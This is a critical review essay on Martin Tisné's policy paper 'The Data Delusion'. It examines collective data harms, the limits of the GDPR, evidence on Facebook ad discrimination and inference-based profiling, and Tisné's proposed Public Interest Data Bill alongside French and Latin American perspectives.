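# Martin Tisné's Essay "The Data Delusion" on Collective Data Harms

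## The essay and the data protection law it criticised

*The Data Delusion* is a nine-page policy paper by Martin Tisné, published in July 2020 by Stanford University's Cyber Policy Center, about the harm that data analysis can do to people as members of groups. Marietje Schaake, the centre's international policy director and a former Dutch member of the European Parliament, edited it. Tisné was then managing director of Luminate, a philanthropic organisation that Pierre and Pam Omidyar founded in 2018, and ran its work on data and digital rights. The paper has five pages of argument and a one-page outline of a bill, and most of the scholarship is in its 42 endnotes. Tisné wrote more for policymakers than for scholars. The paper came out in English, Spanish and Portuguese.

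"The Data Delusion" appeared between two public arguments about privacy. The Cambridge Analytica scandal, over a consultancy that profiled American voters to target them with political messages, broke in March 2018. In the spring of 2020, governments were turning to contact-tracing apps against Covid-19, and critics were warning about privacy. Tisné thought the argument about apps was too narrow, because schools, offices, transport and health systems were becoming places of surveillance at the same time. He thought people who weighed only their own loss of privacy against a health benefit would miss this larger effect.

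Tisné argues that algorithms sort people into groups using patterns found in other people's data, so a person can be harmed by data they never gave and could not withhold. He argues that laws giving individuals control over "their" data cannot prevent this on their own, and that governments should regulate automated systems directly and create collective rights alongside individual ones. He wanted to keep privacy law. In Schaake and Tisné's Q&A on *The Data Delusion*, which Stanford published the same month, he called individual privacy a necessary but not sufficient foundation for regulating AI.

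### How data protection law works

Data protection law is based on a relationship between a data subject and a data controller. The data subject is a living person whom some piece of information identifies or could identify. The data controller is the organisation that decides why and how to process that information. Such information is called personal data, and it includes names and addresses as well as location traces and browsing histories that someone could link back to a person.

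Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since May 2018, a controller needs a legal ground to process personal data. Consent is the best known of the six grounds. The others include the performance of a contract and the controller's own "legitimate interests", so a company can often process data without asking for consent. Data subjects have the right to find out what data a controller holds about them and get a copy, have errors corrected, have data erased in some circumstances, and object to certain uses such as direct marketing. If the controller refuses, they can complain to a national regulator (in Britain the Information Commissioner's Office, or ICO) or go to court.

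Nearly all of this depends on someone noticing that a particular controller has mishandled data about them. Tisné aimed much of his rhetoric at consent, which is only part of the GDPR, but his complaint that the law relies on individuals to come forward applies to far more of it.

### Where the argument came from

Tisné had published the essay's main idea about eighteen months earlier in *It's time for a bill of data rights* (Tisné, 2018), an MIT Technology Review article that attacked the popular slogan "you own your data". The people he argued against included the legal scholar Eric Posner, the virtual-reality pioneer Jaron Lanier, the economist Glen Weyl (whom he thanks for advice in the 2020 paper) and the heads of Facebook and Apple. He wrote that nobody can own the trail they leave online in the way they own a bicycle, and that one person's data is of little use to an insurer or a marketer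 until it is combined with similar data from thousands of others. Refusing consent does not help much either, he argued, since an organisation can extrapolate from the people who did not refuse.

In 2018 Tisné proposed three rights in place of data ownership: security against unreasonable surveillance, freedom from covert manipulation of one's behaviour, and freedom from unfair discrimination on the basis of data. He already saw the problem as collective, but these rights were still mostly individual, and two of them open with the words "No person shall".

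In a passage that Boing Boing (2018) reprinted, Tisné also likened losses of privacy to greenhouse gases, which do damage only in large quantities. The following year he used the comparison as the title of a blog post, *Data isn't the new oil, it's the new CO2*, which responded to a BBC radio debate in which panellists had blamed people for giving their privacy away. He replied that people have to consent if they want to use the service at all. He added an argument that he thought less familiar: "We are bound by other people's consent." Someone who stays off Facebook gains little when everyone around them has joined. The 2020 paper repeats the point almost word for word, but replaces "bound" with "prisoners".

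In his endnotes, Tisné credits academics who had already explored some of these ideas. Edward Bloustein's "The Right to Huddle", from the 1970s, dealt with group privacy among people who confide in one another and want the confidence kept. *Group Privacy*, a collection edited by Linnet Taylor, Luciano Floridi and Bart van der Sloot, shifted the focus to groups that data analysis creates, and Brent Mittelstadt asked what privacy could mean for such groups. Members of the groups Bloustein described know who else belongs, but people grouped by an algorithm usually don't know who else is in theirs, so they cannot easily organise or complain.

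Sandra Wachter, a legal scholar who read the paper in draft, seems to have shaped it most. Tisné cites her work on a right to "reasonable inferences", which would protect people from conclusions that companies draw about them without good grounds. He also credits her with the comparison to non-discrimination law, which covers both individuals and groups, and with the observation that people seldom act together against a harm they cannot see.

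### A history of rights, and a correction

Tisné traced how the law came to centre on the individual. In his account, human rights law after 1945 concentrated on groups because the Nazi state had murdered Jews, Roma and others for belonging to one. The new concept of genocide named a crime against a group as such. With the rise of computing in the 1970s, the focus shifted to individual privacy. France passed a data protection law in 1978, and in 1980 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, issued guidelines that popularised informed consent. The French law inspired the EU's 1995 directive on personal data, which in turn inspired the GDPR. Tisné found it ironic that legislators turned from groups to individuals just as technology firms were moving from studying individual behaviour to studying groups.

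The postwar part of this account is too simple, because protections for groups and for individuals developed together. The UN General Assembly adopted the Genocide Convention on 9 December 1948 and, the next day, the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, most of which sets out what "everyone" is entitled to.

Luminate itself corrected the later part in 2021, when it acknowledged, after talking to digital rights experts in Latin America, that the swing of the 1970s "did not happen" there. Much of the region was under military dictatorship at the time. According to Javier Pallero, one of the experts, it inherited an idea of the state as all-powerful, and talk of collective interests in data came to mean that the state owned the data. In countries with that history, "collective data rights" can sound like permission for government control, whereas a European reader may take the phrase to mean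 protection from companies.

The correction also affects Tisné's remedy, which relies on regulators. Luminate conceded that the region might need solutions that depend less on the state. One option was prior consultation of affected groups, which Colombia's constitution allows in certain settings. Another was for communities to manage data themselves. The experts did not reject Tisné's diagnosis, though. Luis Fernando García, of the Mexican group R3D, complained that his country's law had adopted the OECD's emphasis on consent, and pointed out that labour law does not let anyone consent to slavery. Luminate's *A new balance for data protection*, by Brazilian researchers, also found the collective approach fruitful.

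### What the GDPR left out in 2020

Article 22 is the GDPR provision that deals most directly with automated decisions. It gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice had not yet interpreted this right, and Tisné read it as excluding most of what worried him.

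One reason is the word "solely". Tisné notes that most automated decisions involve a human at some point, even if that person does little more than follow the computer's output. A loan decision may fall outside the article if an officer reviews the credit score, even one who nearly always follows it. European regulators had advised that a token sign-off does not count as human involvement, which reduces the gap but does not eliminate it. The requirement that a decision have a significant effect excludes more cases. Whether a website shows one person a job advert matters little, but if it consistently shows the advert to fewer women, the total effect may be large. Tisné quotes the legal scholar Michael Veale, who says that decisions that look insignificant for an individual can be "very impactful at group level".

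The GDPR also applies only to personal data. A system that works on anonymised records, or a self-driving car that responds to whatever is on the road, can affect people without processing their personal data.

Article 80(1) lets a person authorise a non-profit organisation to go to the regulator or to court on their behalf. Article 80(2) permits member states to let such organisations act without anyone's authorisation. Tisné thought this obscure clause pointed to the future, and thanked the campaign group Privacy International for explaining it to him.

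The group made its own case that December, in answer to a consultation by the British government's digital department. Privacy International's *Response to the Call for Evidence by DCMS* (2020) said that people complain about what they can see, such as nuisance calls, data breaches and unanswered requests for their own records. Hidden data sharing is discovered only when somebody investigates, often with technical help. Even then, the victims may prefer to stay silent. Few people would want to put their name to a complaint about the popular mental health websites that Privacy International had found passing sensitive data to advertisers, or about the gay dating app Grindr, which Norway's consumer council had found sharing users' locations. Figures from the consultation confirm that organisations made little use of the route that needs authorisation. UK Government (2021) reported that the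 ICO was receiving around 40,000 complaints a year, and that civil society organisations had brought it fewer than 100 cases in total since May 2018.

Tisné writes in an endnote that "only three out of twenty-eight" countries had adopted Article 80(2), which lets organisations act without a mandate, and he blames intense lobbying for making the clause optional. The number matches a June 2019 survey, cited by the UK Government, that found new legislation in Belgium, Denmark and France. But the survey also found that Germany, the Netherlands and Spain already allowed such actions under existing law, which brings the total to six, twice as many as the essay implies. That is still a small minority, and EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, made the same complaint in 2020. In February 2021 Britain, which had by then left the EU, decided not to adopt the clause. Ministers held that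 the ICO could already investigate systemic failings, and they sympathised with businesses that feared more litigation, although the ICO broadly supported the clause's aim.

Tisné hoped that Article 80(2) would let organisations guard against data-driven harms as they do against environmental ones, but it might not do so even if every country adopted it. Pato (2019), in *The Collective Private Enforcement of Data Protection Rights in the EU*, gives reasons for doubt. The clause excludes compensation, so a successful action against an app like Grindr would end in an order to stop sharing the data. Pato also distinguishes general interests, which belong to society as a whole (her example is damage to the environment), from collective interests, which are many similar individual rights added together. Article 80(2) applies where an organisation considers that "the rights of a data subject" have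 been infringed, and Pato concludes that it covers only collective interests. On that reading, it would help a million people whose data a company had secretly misused, but would not address harms that violate no particular person's data rights, which were the harms Tisné cared about most.

### The Carroll case

Tisné gives the example of David Carroll, a professor of media design in New York. Tisné writes that Carroll claimed his data from Cambridge Analytica under British data protection law and then challenged the company's liquidation in the public interest, but a court dismissed his appeal. Tisné concludes from the case that individuals struggle to get a remedy for collective harms.

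The judgment differs from this on several points. Norris (2019), in *Green v Group Ltd & Ors*, records that in January 2017 Carroll asked the firm for all the data it held on him and the source of each item. He found the answer inadequate and sued in March 2018, under the 1998 act that preceded the GDPR. Seven weeks later the companies went into administration, a form of insolvency that automatically halts lawsuits against the firm. No court decided whether Carroll was entitled to the data. The case before Mr Justice Norris in the High Court was a first-instance insolvency application, not an appeal. Carroll supported winding the companies up but objected to the choice of liquidators, because he thought the administrators, whose fees the parent company was underwriting, could not be independent.

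Carroll lost on that question. Norris held that the administrators owed their duty to the creditors as a whole and were not obliged to search 700 terabytes for up to 5,000 items about one man. Carroll's interests counted only as those of a creditor, not of "a curious academic" or a campaigner. The judge agreed that there was a strong case for an independent investigation into how Cambridge Analytica had acquired and used personal data, but he thought that regulators and Parliament should conduct it at public expense, not liquidators at the expense of unpaid creditors.

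The ICO ordered the main trading company to answer Carroll's request properly, and prosecuted it when it failed to do so. The company pleaded guilty and was fined £15,000, but Carroll still did not get his data.

The wider scandal supports Tisné's argument better than this lawsuit does. Critics alleged that the firm had exploited data from 87 million Facebook users, some of whom had filled in surveys that also gave access to information about their friends. But Carroll acknowledged that his own data had not come from Facebook, and he had not yet established that anyone had processed it unlawfully. His defeat shows how insolvency can leave an individual claim unresolved. It is weak evidence that data protection law has no answer to collective harm, because no court considered that question.

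A better test was already under way in *Lloyd v Google*, in which one man was suing on behalf of about four million other users, seeking £750 for each. The case was on its way to the UK Supreme Court. In the conversation with Schaake, Tisné predicted that such claims would not have a lasting impact because they still had to depend on what had happened to particular individuals.

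## How other people's data can harm someone

Tisné never sets out his argument formally, but it has five steps:

1. Technology companies make money mainly from patterns across many people, and any one person's record adds little.
2. Companies can use those patterns to draw conclusions about people who never agreed to share their data.
3. One person's refusal to share data therefore gives that person little protection.
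4. What each person loses is usually too small, or too hard to see, for that person to prove it.
5. A law that waits for individuals to complain will therefore miss much of the harm.

The conclusions in the second step, or inferences, can be right or wrong.

### An example with job seekers

Maximilian Kasy's essay *Individual property rights or collective democratic governance* describes a hypothetical group of job seekers, some of whom will later have to care for children or older relatives. Employers would like to avoid hiring future caregivers, so applicants have a reason to keep quiet about their plans. Kasy gives no figures, and those below are invented.

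Suppose 10,000 people tell a recruitment platform about their plans, and 1,000 of them will have caring duties. The platform also holds ordinary facts about all 10,000, such as age, address and work history. It finds that one combination of these facts, pattern X, is common among the future carers.

| | Will have caring duties | Will not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows pattern X | 480 | 320 | 800 |
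| Does not show it | 520 | 8,680 | 9,200 |
| Total | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |

Among the people with pattern X, 60% will have caring duties, compared with 10% of the whole group. A new applicant has told nobody about her plans but shows pattern X, so the employer's software scores her at 60%. Her data was not used to calculate that figure, and adding it would have changed the score by less than 0.1 percentage points, from 480 out of 800 to either 480 or 481 out of 801.

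An employer that rejected everyone with pattern X would turn away 320 people who will never have caring duties, and would still miss 520 of the 1,000 who will. The filter is crude, but an employer with plenty of applicants might use it anyway.

Kasy criticizes differential privacy, a mathematical way of protecting the people in a dataset. It adds random noise to an analysis so that the results are almost the same whether or not the data include any one person. Formally, if datasets D and D′ differ by one record, an analysis M must satisfy Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] for every set of results S. A smaller ε means stronger protection. With ε close to zero, nobody could work out from the results what any one of the 10,000 had disclosed. But the employer would still learn the 60% figure, because it hardly depends on any single record.

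Kasy argues that the technique can leave people collectively worse off. Once disclosure carries no personal risk, everyone discloses, the employer learns the pattern, and future parents lose jobs. They would have done better if they had all kept quiet, but none of them individually had a reason to. Kasy compares this to subsidising carbon emissions. The harm depends on how the data are used. If a local council used the same pattern to plan nurseries, more disclosure would help the group.

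### What refusing can still do

The example supports a weaker claim than Tisné's statement that machine learning "effectively renders individual denial of consent meaningless". Someone who withholds her data cannot stop companies from learning a pattern, but she can make it harder for them to apply it to her. The employer can score the applicant at 60% only if it can see pattern X in her. If it knows nothing about her age, address or work history, it can do no better than the base rate of 10%. A job applicant can hardly withhold her work history, and an employer may hold a blank form against her. But someone who blocks trackers or stays off a platform keeps from companies some of the facts they need to place her in a group.

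Tisné goes further when he argues that if he stays off Facebook, there are still "just as many data points about me to target". This conflates two kinds of information. A company can use other people's data to learn how people like Tisné tend to behave. That data can also contain facts about Tisné himself, such as when friends upload photographs of him or an address book with his number in it. Neither is likely to provide as much information as years of his own activity on the site.

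His figures on the value of data also need correcting. Tisné writes that in 2018 Facebook earned $10 a year per "active daily user" and $22 billion in total, which implies 2.2 billion users. Facebook's *Q4 2018 Earnings Release* (2019) gives a net income of $22.1 billion, 1.52 billion daily users and 2.32 billion monthly users. That is about $9.50 per monthly user or $14.50 per daily user, so Tisné's $10 appears to be the amount per monthly user, mislabeled as daily.

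The mistake matters little, but the conclusion he draws from the figure is doubtful. He says that the harms an individual can demonstrate are "thus minimal", but a company's profit per user does not measure what a user loses. An applicant who misses out on a job because of pattern X may lose a year's salary, even if her data earned somebody only a few dollars. She would have difficulty demonstrating that harm because she cannot see why she was turned down.

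Viljoen (2021), in *A Relational Theory of Data Governance*, defends the first step better, and without needing a price per user. She argues that the most powerful technology companies collect data mainly to learn how people relate to one another as members of a population. They can then apply what they learn to anyone with the same features, including people who supplied no data.

### The three kinds of harm

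Tisné divides data-driven harms into individual, inferred and optimized. Individual harm comes from data about the person harmed, as when an employer rejects someone because of their age, and he thinks the law already deals with it well. Inferred harm affects someone a system has placed in a group by inference, and the people whose data made the inference possible may not be harmed at all. Optimized harm comes from whatever a machine learning system is set to maximize, such as viewing time, and can affect people who do not use the system. "Collective harm" covers both inferred and optimized harm.

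Tisné's example of inferred harm is a 2017 study in which Michal Kosinski and Yilun Wang, of Stanford University, trained software to guess people's sexuality from their faces. Inverse reported that they used 35,326 images from a dating website. Given five photographs of the same person, the software was right 91% of the time for men and 83% for women. Human judges doing the same task were right 61% of the time for men and 54% for women.

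These percentages are less alarming than they sound. As the Economist pointed out in *Advances in AI are used to spot signs of sexuality*, which Tisné cites, the 91% applies when the software compares two men, one of whom is gay. Dating photographs are also likely to be unusually revealing. In the general population most men are straight, so false alarms can outnumber correct identifications. Suppose that 50 men in 1,000 are gay, and that a system catches 91% of them while wrongly flagging 9% of the rest. It would flag about 45 gay men and about 85 straight ones.

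The basic result has held up, though. Kosinski and Wang's *Author Note* (2022) lists two successful replications by other teams with independently collected data, including Leuner's *A Replication Study* (2019). Whether the software picks up bone structure or grooming matters little for Tisné's argument, since a hostile government could misuse either. But the case shows a risk of harm rather than actual harm. It also has the same limit as the job example, because whoever runs the software needs a photograph of the target. That makes the target a data subject too, with rights under data protection law, although they may never learn that they need to use them.

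The example of optimized harm has weaker support. Tisné, following the academic Zeynep Tufekci, wrote that YouTube's algorithm leads people to ever more extreme videos, such as from jogging to ultramarathons or from political rallies to conspiracy theories. His source was a newspaper opinion article from March 2018, and researchers were already disputing the claim when he repeated it. *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics* (2026) summarises the dispute. Ledwich and Zaitsev found in 2019 that the algorithm tended to favour mainstream media over fringe content, but a large audit in 2020 found that users could reach extremist channels by following recommendations. Later work gives more weight to viewers' own preferences, their subscriptions and links from other sites.

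Part of the difficulty is that some researchers use "sock puppets", automated accounts that imitate viewers. These can record what YouTube recommends, but not whether the recommendations change people's opinions. *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics* instead used data on the behaviour of real participants, including some whose views had become more extreme.

Sock puppets are better suited to finding out what a system favours. *Empire Amplifier* (2026) used automated browsers inside Kyrgyzstan, set to prefer Kyrgyz, to record the videos that YouTube offered on its home page, in search results, in the sidebar and through autoplay. It concluded that the platform was prioritising what it calls colonial content. That would be a different kind of optimized harm, since a community's culture could be crowded out without anyone becoming an extremist. The concept of optimized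 harm therefore doesn't depend on Tufekci's claim, but Tisné presented that claim as fact when it was still in dispute.

### Facebook's job and housing adverts

The essay's best evidence is about advertising. In *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) tested whether Facebook could steer an advert towards one sex or race without the advertiser asking it to. They spent more than $8,500 on hundreds of adverts and compared those with the same target audience but different budgets or content. Facebook decides by auction which advert a user sees, and the result depends on the advertiser's bid and on how relevant Facebook predicts the advert will be to that user.

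Budget and content both skewed the audience. Identical adverts reached an audience that was over 55% male on a very low budget and under 45% male on a high one, probably because advertisers compete harder for women, so an advertiser with a small budget loses more of the auctions to reach them. Content made a much bigger difference. Adverts for bodybuilding could go to audiences that were over 80% male, and adverts for cosmetics to audiences over 90% female.

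The team also made some images almost completely transparent, so that people saw a blank white square but software could still read the picture. Facebook delivered these adverts differently depending on the hidden image. This suggests that Facebook was automatically classifying images and predicting who would be interested, rather than only responding to early clicks.

Adverts for real jobs also reached skewed audiences, even though the target audience was identical each time. In the most extreme cases, the audience was 90% male for lumber industry jobs, 85% female for supermarket cashier jobs and 75% Black for taxi jobs. Ali and colleagues warned that they could not say how Facebook delivered job or housing adverts in general. They also measured who saw an advert, not who applied or got the job. Tisné cites their study as evidence of discrimination in housing, job and credit adverts, but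 it did not test credit adverts.

Tisné does not say whether this harm is inferred or optimized. When an advert's content causes the skew, the harm is both. Facebook infers, partly from other people's behaviour, that a woman is unlikely to click on a lumber advert, and it acts on that inference to get as many clicks as possible. When the budget causes the skew, Facebook does not need to predict what she would like. She misses the advert because other companies have pushed up the price of reaching her, which is closer to optimized harm alone. The two categories often describe parts of one process, since an inference does no harm until someone uses it.

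These results describe Facebook's system in 2019. In 2022 its parent company, Meta, settled a case with the US Department of Justice and agreed to reduce racial and gender skew in housing adverts. Its Variance Reduction System adjusts bids while an advert runs. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, tested the system on 36 pairs of identical adverts, with the correction switched on for one advert in each pair. They measured variance, which is roughly the share of an advert's views that would have to move between groups to match the audience eligible to see it.

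In all 18 pairs that tested for race, racial variance was above 10% without the correction and below 10% with it. However, the researchers had no access to Meta's target and estimated it by averaging the corrected adverts, which may make the system look more effective than it is.

With the correction, adverts reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and the price of reaching each person rose by 12%. In four of six comparisons using an advert for a hair product, both groups saw it less often, so the system had reduced inequality partly by showing the advert to fewer people.

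Meta had voluntarily extended the system to job and credit adverts, but it achieved little there. The audience for the hair advert was 60–65% Black without the correction, 43–44% Black when the researchers labelled it as a housing advert, and 55–60% Black when they labelled it as a job or credit advert. This was a small test, with one product and three audiences, but it suggests that the skew Ali and colleagues found persisted where the settlement did not apply.

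Meta's remedy for bad inferences itself relies on inferring users' race from their surnames and postcodes. The company leaves people of unknown gender out of the gender calculation. *Into the Unknown* (2026) deals with how to correct skew when demographic data are missing.

### Who is harmed

Nathalie Smuha, a legal scholar at the Belgian university KU Leuven, published a related account, *Beyond the individual*, in 2021. She does not cite Tisné and seems to have reached similar conclusions separately. She classifies harms by whose interests suffer, whereas Tisné classifies them mainly by how they come about.

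A woman who never sees an advert for a well-paid job suffers individual harm. If Facebook shows the advert to fewer women generally, the women who miss it suffer what Smuha calls collective harm. Smuha means only the sum of their individual harms, which is narrower than Tisné's use of the term. Smuha's third type, societal harm, is damage to an interest that everyone shares, such as equality, democracy or the rule of law. Even men who saw the advert have an interest in living in a society that treats women equally.

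Smuha also explains more precisely than Tisné why individual claims fail. People may not know that a system has harmed them, or may be unable to prove it, which she calls the knowledge gap problem. The harm may be too small to justify the cost of a challenge (the threshold problem). Or someone may accept a practice because they gain from it, leaving others to bear the consequences (the egocentrism problem). The job seeker's main obstacle is the knowledge gap, while someone who missed a single advert would also face the threshold problem. Even a claimant who overcame all three problems would usually be suing over her own loss, not the damage to society.

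Viljoen sees data as a relation between people, because companies use information about one person to learn about others. Her term "social informational harm" means harm to third parties from the collection or use of someone's information, which is very close to Tisné's inferred harm. But she pays more attention than he does to benefits that arise the same way. Hospital records can improve treatment for people who are not in them, just as the job seekers' answers can hurt someone who gave none. In her view, giving each person more control would leave some social harms in place and could block useful research. She thinks data collection is wrong when it creates or worsens inequality, whether or not each person agreed to it.

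### Whether an accurate guess is a breach of privacy

Some specialists would deny that the job seeker has suffered a privacy breach. In *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data*, Pilgram, Dankar and colleagues (2025) asked 13 experts how to measure privacy in artificial datasets that imitate real ones. After three rounds of scoring, 11 experts agreed with the statement that disclosing a sensitive attribute is meaningful only for people in the original data, and that penalising accurate predictions about anyone else "requires a broader ethical framework". One expert was neutral and one disagreed.

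They reason that research is supposed to produce knowledge about people outside the sample. If a study finds that smokers are more likely to get cancer, a doctor can infer something about a smoker who never took part, and few people would say that the study invaded that patient's privacy. Pilgram and colleagues therefore recommend comparing predictions about people in the data with predictions about people outside it, and counting only the difference as disclosure. In the job example, that difference would be close to zero because the software gives everyone with pattern X a score of about 60%. The dataset could pass the test and still help an employer screen out future parents.

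Such people may still have a complaint, despite the vote. The organisers asked what a privacy metric should measure, and they chose panellists for their technical expertise, leaving out ethicists and patients' representatives. They also acknowledged that some legal scholars regard inferences about outsiders as possible privacy violations. In the journal version, Pilgram and colleagues (2025) say that releasing and analysing data can harm people who are not in it, and that responsible use must take account of harm to groups.

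Tisné could best reply by accepting the technical point and arguing that the wrong lies in how someone uses the inference. A council could use pattern X to plan nurseries, and an employer could use it to reject applicants. Both would rely on the same data and the same 60% figure, but only the employer would harm the applicants. This reply makes "data protection" a slightly misleading name for what the applicants need, but it supports Tisné's proposal to regulate automated systems directly. It also covers people the software classifies correctly. An employer that rejects everyone with pattern X treats the 480 future carers as badly as the 320 people it has misjudged, and a more accurate model would help only the 320.

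## The proposed Public Interest Data Bill and the objections to it

### What the comparison with CO2 supports

Tisné bases his remedy on a comparison between data and carbon dioxide. He writes that a person's own carbon footprint affects them less than a neighbour's car or a factory on another continent. Environmental law therefore does not always require an individual victim to prove an injury. He says that requiring every data claim to show harm to one person is like requiring a case about a whole country's emissions to prove their effect on one individual.

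Smuha develops the same analogy in more detail and finds several similarities. A single polluting act may be almost harmless, the damage may appear much later, and so many people contribute to it that few feel responsible. Much the same is true when thousands of employers each run an advert that reaches slightly fewer women.

The analogy with CO2 is weaker when it comes to what causes the harm. A tonne of CO2 has about the same effect on the climate whoever emits it, so governments can add up emissions and set a target. The effect of a thousand records about job applicants depends on how they are used, and collecting fewer would hinder the council that plans nurseries as well as the employer that rejects future carers. Data is also often what produces the benefit, whereas CO2 is a waste product.

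Collective harms are also hard to measure. Smuha says that damage to the rule of law, for example, is harder to monitor than an oil spill, though she thinks regulators could break such interests into parts and track those, as existing rule-of-law indexes do.

Even climate cases sometimes rely on individual rights. Tisné cites the Urgenda case, which established that the Dutch government had a legal duty to cut emissions. Smuha describes it as a case that used individual human rights to serve a wider cause, and warns that courts in such cases usually still want proof of individual harm. The comparison with CO2 is a good argument about who should be able to complain, but a poor guide to what the law should restrict. Tisné's bill is mostly consistent with that distinction, since it regulates automated systems and doesn't limit the amount of data.

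### What environmental law would require of AI

Under EU rules, authorities must consider an environmental impact assessment before they approve a project likely to have significant effects, and the public can comment on it. Smuha would require something similar of a public body that wanted to use AI in its decisions. Before designing or buying the system, the body would assess its likely effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, publish the assessment and invite comments. Independent auditors could check the system once it was running.

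She also suggests an equivalent of the European Environment Agency, which gathers and publishes independent information about the environment. Job seekers cannot see how software has scored them, and few campaign groups have the expertise to find out.

Smuha's other model is the Aarhus Convention, a treaty on environmental rights. People can ask public authorities for environmental information without giving a reason, comment on planned decisions, and go to court if an authority ignores these rights, though countries can set some conditions on who may sue. She would apply such rights to public bodies' AI systems, including those bought from companies, and wants policymakers to consider extending them to private services such as social media platforms.

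Tisné's bill includes impact assessments and some rights to information. It has no independent monitoring agency, and it does not say whether an organisation could take a company to court.

### The bill, clause by clause

The bill is a one-page outline, not a draft statute. Tisné builds it around "hard accountability", a term from the political scientist Jonathan Fox. Soft accountability obliges institutions to answer for what they do, and hard accountability adds the power to punish them. Tisné wants people to know where automated decisions are made and whom they affect, to have a say in those decisions, and to be able to demand reasons for them, with sanctions to enforce this.

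One clause of the bill would require firms and governments to open up the data and source code behind high-risk algorithms. An algorithm would count as high-risk if there was evidence that its effects were unequal, for instance on marginalised communities. This is partly circular, because outsiders often need access to a system before they can show that its effects are unequal. The outline also doesn't explain how a firm could open up its data without exposing the people in it. A recruitment platform that published 10,000 people's family plans would create a new harm. Giving auditors controlled access would be safer, but the clause does not mention it.

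The bill would require firms and governments to publish impact assessments of how their algorithms affect groups, complete them before any high-risk system went into use, and renew them regularly. Renewal matters because some effects appear only in use. For example, Facebook could not have told from its code how rival advertisers' budgets would skew the audience for a job advert. The US Algorithmic Accountability Act, a 2019 bill that stalled in Congress, would also have required assessments. Tisné notes criticisms that it relied on a weak enforcer, the Federal Trade Commission, gave the public no meaningful input, and did not clearly require firms to publish the results.

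The bill would close the gaps that Tisné found in Article 22 of the GDPR by covering partly automated decisions, small adjustments that add up, processes that are not really decisions, and systems that use no personal data. It would clearly cover Facebook's delivery of job adverts, but also a great deal of harmless software. The outline calls for "full transparency and accountability of automation" without limiting this to high-risk systems, but a workable statute would need a threshold.

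Tisné says public participation must be "empowered and not merely consultative". He objects to consultations in which officials ask for views and then move on, but he does not say what would happen if the public opposed a system. Under the environmental rules that Smuha describes, officials must take comments into account and give reasons for their decision. These rules do not give the public a veto, but a court can check whether officials have followed them.

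Tisné's outline of the bill names no penalties and does not say who would impose them. He is more concerned with regulators' capacity to enforce the law. The GDPR already allowed fines of up to 4% of a company's annual turnover, but regulators had imposed few, and half of Europe's data protection regulators had five or fewer technical experts. He would also fund the bodies that enforce other laws, including labour and discrimination law. He suggests in an endnote that stronger workers' rights may help Amazon's workers more than a law about the technology would.

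Under the bill, organisations as well as individuals could lodge requests and obtain the weightings that a system applied to a person or group. A campaign group could ask how an employer's software treated people who fit a particular pattern, without first finding a rejected applicant.

If the group learned that the software had rejected all of them, nothing in the outline would forbid those rejections. Tisné writes in the essay that societies need laws to restrict the use of data and automation, but his bill mostly sets out procedures. It would expose unfair treatment, but whether that treatment was illegal would depend on other laws, such as discrimination law.

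### The French law behind it

Some of the bill's wording comes almost directly from France's Digital Republic Law of October 2016. According to the Open Government Partnership, the French law has two main provisions on algorithms. A public body that bases a decision about someone on an algorithm must tell that person, who can then ask for the main rules it followed. The law also made source code an administrative document that people can request.

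According to Etalab (2020), the French government office that oversees the law, the administration must explain to the person concerned, on request, how and to what extent the algorithm contributed to the decision, which data it processed and where they came from, which parameters and weightings it applied to that person's case, and what operations it performed. Some duties do not apply to small administrations. From 1 July 2020, the month Tisné's essay appeared, a fully automated decision without the required notice was void.

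The French rules are wider than Article 22. A government amendment, the Assemblée nationale's *Amendement n° 10* (2018), explains that they cover any decision based wholly or partly on an algorithm. According to data.gouv.fr's *Les algorithmes publics*, they also cover decisions about companies and associations.

| | GDPR, Article 22 | French law | The bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Companies and public bodies | Public bodies | Companies and public bodies |
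| Partly automated decisions | No | Yes | Yes |
| Limited to personal data | Yes | No | No |
| Source code | Not covered | Available on request | Open for high-risk systems |
| Who can ask how a system treated someone | The person affected | The person affected | Individuals and organisations |

Tisné gives the example of a student who wants to know whether a university's algorithm gave more weight to grades or to home address. The example was already out of date, because a 2018 law had set narrower rules for universities' own selection algorithms, and in 2019 France's highest administrative court refused a student union access to one such algorithm.

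Enforcement has been a wider problem. Under the Journal officiel's *Décret n° 2017-330 du 14 mars 2017* (2017), an administration that does not reply to a request within a month is deemed to have refused it. Odap, an observatory of public algorithms, told a hearing of the Assemblée nationale in the 2025–26 session that opacity persisted despite the pioneering law, and that even the existence of some systems was not disclosed. People who do not know that a system exists can make little use of a right to request information about it. Odap has been compiling its own inventory, and 70 volunteers worked on the 2025 edition.

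In his May 2021 MIT Technology Review article, *Collective data rights can stop big tech from obliterating privacy*, Tisné discussed the French law alongside collective redress, which the EU had recently agreed to extend to all its member states. This was a change of emphasis from his conversation with Schaake the previous July, when he had predicted that such claims would have no lasting impact. He now argued that class actions could add up many small losses and force companies to change their practices, as they had helped to do with tobacco. The difficulty was getting the information needed to sue. Under the French law, an advocacy group could request source code without finding a "perfect plaintiff" who could prove harm.

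The combination is promising but incomplete. The French law covers only public bodies, but the companies in his title are private. Class actions combine individual injuries, so they would not address what Smuha calls societal harm.

### Replies from Latin America

Luminate, Tisné's own employer, published the Latin American experts' responses itself in 2021. Most of their doubts were about the remedy.

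Valente and Brito Cruz, of the Brazilian research centre InternetLab, ask whether a Public Interest Data Bill would be based on democracy, equality, human dignity or some other value. They argue that a term as open as "public interest" gives officials discretion, which is dangerous where business interests can easily capture governments. They compare the term with "sustainable development", whose meaning rival groups fought over for years.

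One reply is that "public interest" appears in the bill's title but not in its clauses, though these contain other vague terms, such as "meaningful" input. Valente and Brito Cruz themselves offer a better reply, which is that Brazilian law already protects "collective and diffuse interests" in environmental and consumer cases, so the country's institutions have experience applying broad ideas to particular disputes. They quote the researcher Rafael Zanatta, who considers Brazil ahead of Europe in collective protection but behind it in data protection. Brazil could therefore adapt existing procedures, but a country without them would have to build more from scratch.

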